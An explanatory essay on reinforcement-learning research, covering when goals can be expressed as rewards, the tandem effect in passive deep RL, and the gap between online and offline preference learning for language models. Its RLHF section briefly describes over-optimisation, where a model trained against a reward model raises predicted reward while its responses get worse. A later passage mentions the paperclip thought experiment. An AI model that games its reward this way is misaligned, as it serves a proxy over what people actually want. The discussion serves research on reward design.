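Constraints are a harder test because many goals are naturally stated with them. Bowling and colleagues give an example where each history has two totals. The goal is to maximise the average of the first while keeping the average of the second at 0 or above. Suppose the totals measure a taxi's speed and safety. A fast trip scores 1 for speed and −1 for safety, and a slow trip scores 0 for speed and 1 for safety.

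| Lottery | Average speed | Average safety | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fast or slow with equal odds | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| B: certainly fast | 1 | −1 | No |
| Half A, half certainly slow | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half B, half certainly slow | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

Under this goal, A is better than B because B breaks the limit. When each is mixed with the slow trip, both mixtures are within the limit and the one containing B is faster. The order therefore reverses, which violates independence.

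Continuity also fails, although the paper's example mistakenly counts a history as breaking the limit when the paper's own table shows that it does not. A corrected example uses the same trips. A is better than a slow trip, which is better than B. But A only just meets the limit, so adding any chance of B breaks it, and no mixture of A and B is exactly as good as the slow trip.

Adding the two scores, with weight w on safety, does not solve the problem. A fast trip would be worth 1 − w and a slow trip w. If w is below 0.5, the best policy is always to go fast, which breaks the limit, and if w is above 0.5, it is always to go slowly. At exactly 0.5 every policy ties, including always going fast. Skalse and Abate proved more generally that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if a weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking. Apart from degenerate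 cases, this rules out both giving one objective absolute priority and judging a policy by its worst-scoring objective.

Bowling and colleagues reply that limits on averages are odd because whether the taxi may go fast today can depend on what it would have done if a coin had landed the other way. That seems a strange way to judge a single trip, but it seems more reasonable for someone who runs thousands of taxis and wants to limit the overall accident rate. So the example still shows a real restriction on the reward hypothesis.

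### Risk and a state that remembers

Attitudes to risk cause a different problem. In another example from the same paper, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its goal is a high average total with a penalty for variance, so its score is the average minus λ times the variance. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, and it scores 1.5 − 0.25λ. If it always chooses the opposite of what it first received, its total is always 1, and it scores 1. When λ is above 2, the second strategy scores higher, so the best choice depends on the first reward.

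For any Markov reward, there is an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. If the state does not record the first reward, no Markov reward can make the agent choose the opposite of what it received. Adding the reward received so far to the state solves this, because the agent can then observe whether it received 0 or 1, and a Markov reward can favor choosing the other.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025), with Dabney as last author, turned this idea into a general method. The state includes a running total called the stock, which starts at a number the designer chooses. If there is no discounting, each reward is added to it. The agent predicts the full distribution of future returns for each combination of state and stock, and picks the action whose distribution best serves the designer's objective.

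For example, an agent that should collect exactly three apples can start with a stock of −3 and aim to finish as close to 0 as possible. Changing the initial stock to −2 makes the same trained agent collect two. The team built a neural-network version by adding the stock to QR-DQN, and a single trained agent could reach different requested scores in *Pong*.

The paper also shows that an ordinary reward is enough when the objective is the average of some function f of the final total and there is no discounting. The reward at each step is then the change in f(stock). In the apple example, each of the first three apples earns 1 and a fourth earns −1. This is the history-dependent reward of Bowling and colleagues, except that the agent only has to remember one number.

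Objectives that are not averages of this kind have no equivalent reward, even with the stock. The variance penalty appears to be one of them. With λ at 3, a guaranteed total of 1 scores 1, and an even chance of 1 or 2 scores 0.75. Mixing each half and half with a guaranteed total of 2 changes the scores to 0.75 and about 1.19, which reverses the order and violates independence. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem in their example to the fifth axiom alone. Adding memory corrects the agent's best choice in that example, but it cannot reproduce the whole ranking.

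The ranking matters because, as Skalse and Abate point out, learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so a reward also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly. Their theorem on risk applies to agents without added memory. For discount factors of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank every conceivable trajectory the same way, their returns can differ only in scale and by a constant. No Markov reward can therefore replace the return with its logarithm, a common way to model caution. The stock removes this obstacle in undiscounted tasks of limited length.

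A reward can express only some goals that involve rules an agent must never break. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that if the rule is a minimum return and some policy can guarantee it, penalising the average shortfall is enough, since the average is zero only if there is never a shortfall. But a goal under which every chance of a violation is equally unacceptable, whether 1% or 99%, has no equivalent reward. Their method can still optimise this goal in undiscounted tasks of limited length, which suggests that some goals are easier to pursue directly than through a reward.

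### Is reward enough for intelligence?

These results are sometimes confused with the debate about the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which concerns intelligence, not goals. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To do well, the agent might have to learn to recognise pebbles, understand tides and persuade people to help. A goal that no reward can express does not refute the hypothesis, because a simple reward could still produce great intelligence. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objected instead that the hypothesis is too vague to mean much.

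In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that intelligent beings have to balance several objectives, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, and that one number cannot represent every way of balancing them. They also argued that an agent that tracks its objectives separately can adapt faster when priorities change. They accepted that evolution optimises a single objective, reproductive fitness, but pointed out that the animals it produced pursue many objectives.

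Their argument is strongest as advice about design. As they acknowledge, an agent trained on one number could develop several internal objectives, so the need for several does not show that a single reward is insufficient for intelligence. They are also concerned about safety, and compare the pebble collector to the thought experiment of an AI that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. They argue that separate objectives would make an agent's trade-offs easier for people to inspect and correct.

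### Specifying an AI's goals

The theorems show that a reward can express any goal that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, if the reward can depend on the full history. But the designer of an AI system may have to give the agent a memory, know the environment in advance or hold preferences that are more coherent than people's usually are. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues recommend that designers recognise what they give up by writing a goal as a reward, and consider other ways to describe goals.

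Bowling and colleagues respond to the evidence that people often choose irrationally by distinguishing a person's goal from the person's behaviour in pursuing it. This distinction helps a designer who can state a coherent goal. It seems to help less when a system has to infer the reward from people's choices, because those choices are then its main evidence. Skalse and Abate note that most algorithms for learning rewards assume a single Markov reward, and that this assumption is often wrong.

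The existence of a reward also does not mean that anyone can write it down. Vamplew and colleagues point out that we can describe a squirrel's behaviour as maximising "survival" without knowing how to build a reward that would produce squirrel-like behaviour. Ávila Pires and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Knox and others of published reward functions for self-driving cars. Even the most cautious function would have rated as acceptable a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers.

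The theorems also don't show that an agent trained on the right reward will adopt the intended goal. This is an inference from the papers' scope. They compare the values of policies, and the 2021 paper explicitly sets aside the effect of reward on learning. An agent receives rewards only in the situations it encounters. If two policies behave identically in all of those situations and differ elsewhere, training gives them the same reward, even if the designer wanted only one of them.

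## Why does it matter who generates the training data?

An agent's actions affect what it encounters, so learning from its own attempts may differ from learning from a record of another agent's. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested this with pairs of agents in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They borrowed the idea from a 1963 psychology experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled the movement producing it developed adequate vision.

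In the AI version, an active agent plays an Atari game and learns as usual. A passive agent learns from the same batches of the active agent's experience, in the same order. The two agents have the same kind of network and learning rule, and differ only in their random starting weights. After every million steps, the researchers tested each agent by letting it play alone.

The passive agent generally failed to learn from data that were good enough for the active one. The paper shows this "tandem effect" in learning curves for 57 games but does not summarize it in one number. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 games, the passive agent greatly overestimated some action-values, and the errors kept growing.

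Suppose going left is worth 5 and going right is worth 2. The active agent has learned this and nearly always goes left, so the shared data contain few moves to the right. If the passive agent wrongly values going right at 6, it will go right in every test. It does not learn from the tests, so the mistake persists. An active agent with the same wrong value would go right, receive 2 and correct its estimate.

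### What causes the tandem effect

One possible cause was bootstrapping, which means learning a prediction from other predictions, as temporal-difference learning does. When the passive agent learned from the active agent's predictions instead of its own, it stopped overestimating values but still played much worse than the active agent. Bootstrapping therefore makes the problem worse but is not the main cause.

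The range of actions in the data mattered more. The passive agent came closer to the active agent's performance when the active agent took more random actions. A larger store of past experience mostly delayed the failure. Replacing 10–20% of the passive agent's data with its own experience shrank the gap substantially, and an even mixture closed it.

In another version, the passive agent began as an exact copy of a trained active agent. The researchers then froze the active agent and trained the copy on data from the frozen agent's play. The copy started out playing well and learned only from data generated by the policy it started with, yet its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games.

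The third factor is the neural network. A table stores each action-value separately, but in a network, learning about common actions also changes the predictions for rare ones. When the passive agent shared all of the active agent's layers except the last, and trained only its own last layer, it played as well as the active agent.

Ostrovski and colleagues conjectured that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution unless something else restrains the network, which goes further than their evidence. In a 2020 study, Agarwal and others had successfully trained agents on stored Atari data. Ostrovski and colleagues suspect the results differed because that dataset was much larger, with 200 million steps compared with the one million their own agents stored.

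### Making use of old experience

Most Atari agents learn from old experience as well as new. DQN keeps its latest million steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Several papers by Dabney and others in ML Anthology are about using such data better. *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced R2D2, an agent that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once and combines replay with a network that has memory. The tandem effect appears in R2D2 too.

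Stored data come from older policies, so an agent may need to reweight the data. If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.2 and the current one chooses it with probability 0.4, counting each of those steps twice corrects the average. Dabney co-wrote two papers on these off-policy corrections in 2020. Reweighting cannot help with actions that never occur in the data, which is one reason to explore. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2021) has the agent repeat a random action for several steps, which takes it further from its usual path than separate random moves would.

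*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) uses outcomes to work out which actions mattered. If an agent opens a certain door in half of its attempts, but in 90% of those that end in treasure, opening the door probably helped.

Other papers concern what a network should learn to represent. Successor features, from a 2017 paper, separate the prediction of what the agent will encounter from the reward attached to it, so the agent can reuse that prediction when the rewards change. *The Value-Improvement Path* (2021) treats the values of an agent's successive policies as one sequence, and proposes training the network's features on past values so that the features also suit future values.

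A network trained on shifting targets can gradually lose its ability to fit new ones. Dabney and Clare Lyle have written several papers about this loss of plasticity, beginning with *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Plasticity loss might seem to explain why the copied agents collapsed, since their networks had already trained for a long time.

An experiment in the tandem paper counts against that explanation. The researchers trained copied networks, and then networks with fresh random weights, to predict without bootstrapping the actual returns in the frozen agent's games. Both kinds of network learned to predict the returns well, so the copies could still learn. But the copies' play collapsed, and the fresh networks never played better than chance. The networks had learned the values of common actions but misjudged rare ones.

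*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), which Dabney also co-wrote, defines plasticity differently, as how much an agent's observations influence its actions. Empowerment is how much the agent's actions influence its later observations. A chess program that has stopped learning still responds to its opponent's moves, so it has plasticity in this sense.

### Learning from human preferences

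An Atari game supplies a score, but there is no such score for a helpful answer or a good summary. Developers of language models therefore often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It usually gives each response y a number r(y) and assumes that

chance that people prefer y to y′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

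If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%. The language model then generates responses and learns to produce ones with higher rewards. A penalty limits how far it moves from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage.

The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates people's preferences. Past a certain point, further training raises the predicted reward but makes the responses worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation and connect it to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

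Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from 2023, omits the reward model and trains the language model directly on stored comparisons. This is simpler and takes less compute, but the model no longer learns from its own new responses.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, found a weakness in DPO. If people prefer one response 80% of the time, a small sample may show it winning every comparison. DPO then pushes the other response's probability towards zero, however strong the penalty is meant to be. They proposed an alternative called IPO, and thanked Dabney for sponsoring the work. For a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, IPO minimises

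loss = (h − 1/(2τ))²

h = log[π(y₁)/π(y₂)] − log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)]

Here π is the model being trained, π_ref is the reference model and τ is the strength of the penalty. The quantity h measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the preferred response. If τ is 1, the target for h is 0.5, so the odds should grow by a factor of about 1.6. If τ is 0.1, the target is 5 and the factor is about 148. So a stronger penalty keeps the model closer to the reference.

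### The online and offline study

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used IPO to compare the two ways of training. Dabney is the last of the eleven authors. According to the contribution statement, Yunhao Tang initiated the project, ran experiments and wrote the draft, while Dabney was one of five people who "contributed to additional hypotheses". The paper uses β for τ and gives the target in the IPO loss as β/2. That must be a misprint, because the text says that a larger β means a stronger penalty. The paper's appendix implies 1/(2β), and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the same target as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues.

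The team used four public datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chat Arena conversations. A "golden" judge with 11 billion parameters relabelled every comparison in place of human raters. The offline method trained a language model with 770 million parameters directly on these comparisons. The online method first used them to train a preference model of the same size, which then ranked new responses from the language model during training.

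Both methods therefore started with the same information about preferences. In Atari, an active agent gets true scores for its new attempts, but here the online model got only predictions from a network trained on the old data, so it was not obvious that fresh responses would help.

The researchers plotted each model's win rate, as decided by the golden judge, against its distance from the starting model. The opponent was a fixed model trained with direct access to the judge. With both methods, the win rate rose and then fell as distance increased, as expected from over-optimisation. Models trained online generally won more often at the same distance, and their peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, although earlier work had tuned that setting extensively on summarisation.

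### Five explanations for the gap

Online training might cover a wider range of responses. To test this, the team saved all the data from an online run and used them for offline training. Training on the data in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly, because both runs started from the same weights. Light shuffling did no harm, but training on thoroughly shuffled data was little better than ordinary offline training. The order seems to matter because, in an online run, each response arrives when the model is likely to produce it.

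**Data quality.** The stored responses might be too poor. The team replaced them with pairs from a fully trained online model, but offline training on these barely improved on the starting model. It worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model, even though those responses were worse.

A language model can judge a pair of responses by favouring the one that training has made relatively more likely. Offline models agreed with the golden judge on 60–70% of the stored pairs, and online models on less than 50%. But the online models wrote better responses, and among the offline models, classification accuracy had little relation to win rate.

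This is possible because accuracy depends only on the relative likelihood of two responses. Suppose training lowers the preferred response from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 10% to 1%. The model now ranks them correctly, but 14 percentage points have gone to other responses, which may be bad. The team found that preferred responses became less likely during training, most of all in offline training.

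The loss function might cause the gap, because IPO focuses on the contrast between two responses. To test this, the team instead trained the model to imitate the better response in each pair. The gap remained on most datasets, but training on shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. Coverage therefore explains the gap better with this loss than with IPO.

Increasing the language models' size to 3 billion and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap only slowly. Larger models benefited more from the shuffled online data on two of the three tasks in this test, so coverage may matter more as models grow.

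Chat Arena was often an exception. Shuffled data came much closer to online performance there, even with IPO. When the models imitated the better response, offline training did as well as online training or slightly better. With 3-billion-parameter models, the two performed similarly under IPO.

Tang and colleagues concluded that their findings imply "the fundamental necessity of on-policy learning for AI alignment". Their results are clearer evidence that on-policy learning helps than that it is necessary. They deny that offline methods must do worse, since a developer who keeps refreshing the stored responses is effectively training online. They also acknowledge not using state-of-the-art models. The judge was simulated and belonged to the same model family as the preference model, which may have made its choices easier to learn than those of real people.

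### Later evidence

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) found a large gap with a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained it with DPO and varied how often the model that generated the responses received the latest weights. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, with GPT-4 as the judge.

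| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 27.3% |
| Offline | 53.2% |
| Responses refreshed every 10 updates | 81.6% |
| Fully online | 83.1% |

The small difference between the last two rows fits Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling does no harm. On mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, even refreshing every 100 updates matched online training.

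*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation. Each round of online training brings the model closer to the target, so its next responses are more informative. In the paper's simplified setting, cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about twice as much data online, but up to 100 times as much offline. But the theory assumes that a perfect judge makes every new comparison, so it does not fully explain why online training also works better with a judge trained on the old data.

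In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) attribute much of the gap to the separate preference model. In their experiments, this model estimated preferences more accurately than a language model trained with DPO on the same data. They used its estimates to train a language model on the stored responses. For example, if the preference model gave the winning response a 70% chance of being preferred, the language model learned from a label between 70% and 100%. This method matched a version of DPO that periodically generates new responses, and took about 42% less training time.

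A better judge cannot be the whole explanation, because Lanchantin and colleagues used the same reward model for offline and online training and still found a gap of 30 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues accept that fresh data probably matter too. Both could contribute, and their relative importance may depend on the task. However, according to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), online DPO cannot make up for a language model that cannot represent the best policy.

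Online methods are now common. Lanchantin and colleagues describe GRPO, which scores each fresh response against the average for its group, as widely used since its success in training reasoning models. Leading AI companies do not seem to have published enough about their current models to show how they combine fresh and stored responses. There is still reason to keep some stored data because, as *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out, a model that learns from its own responses has trouble acquiring behaviour it rarely produces. If it never solves a certain kind of problem, its fresh responses contain no solution to reward, but a stored dataset might contain one.
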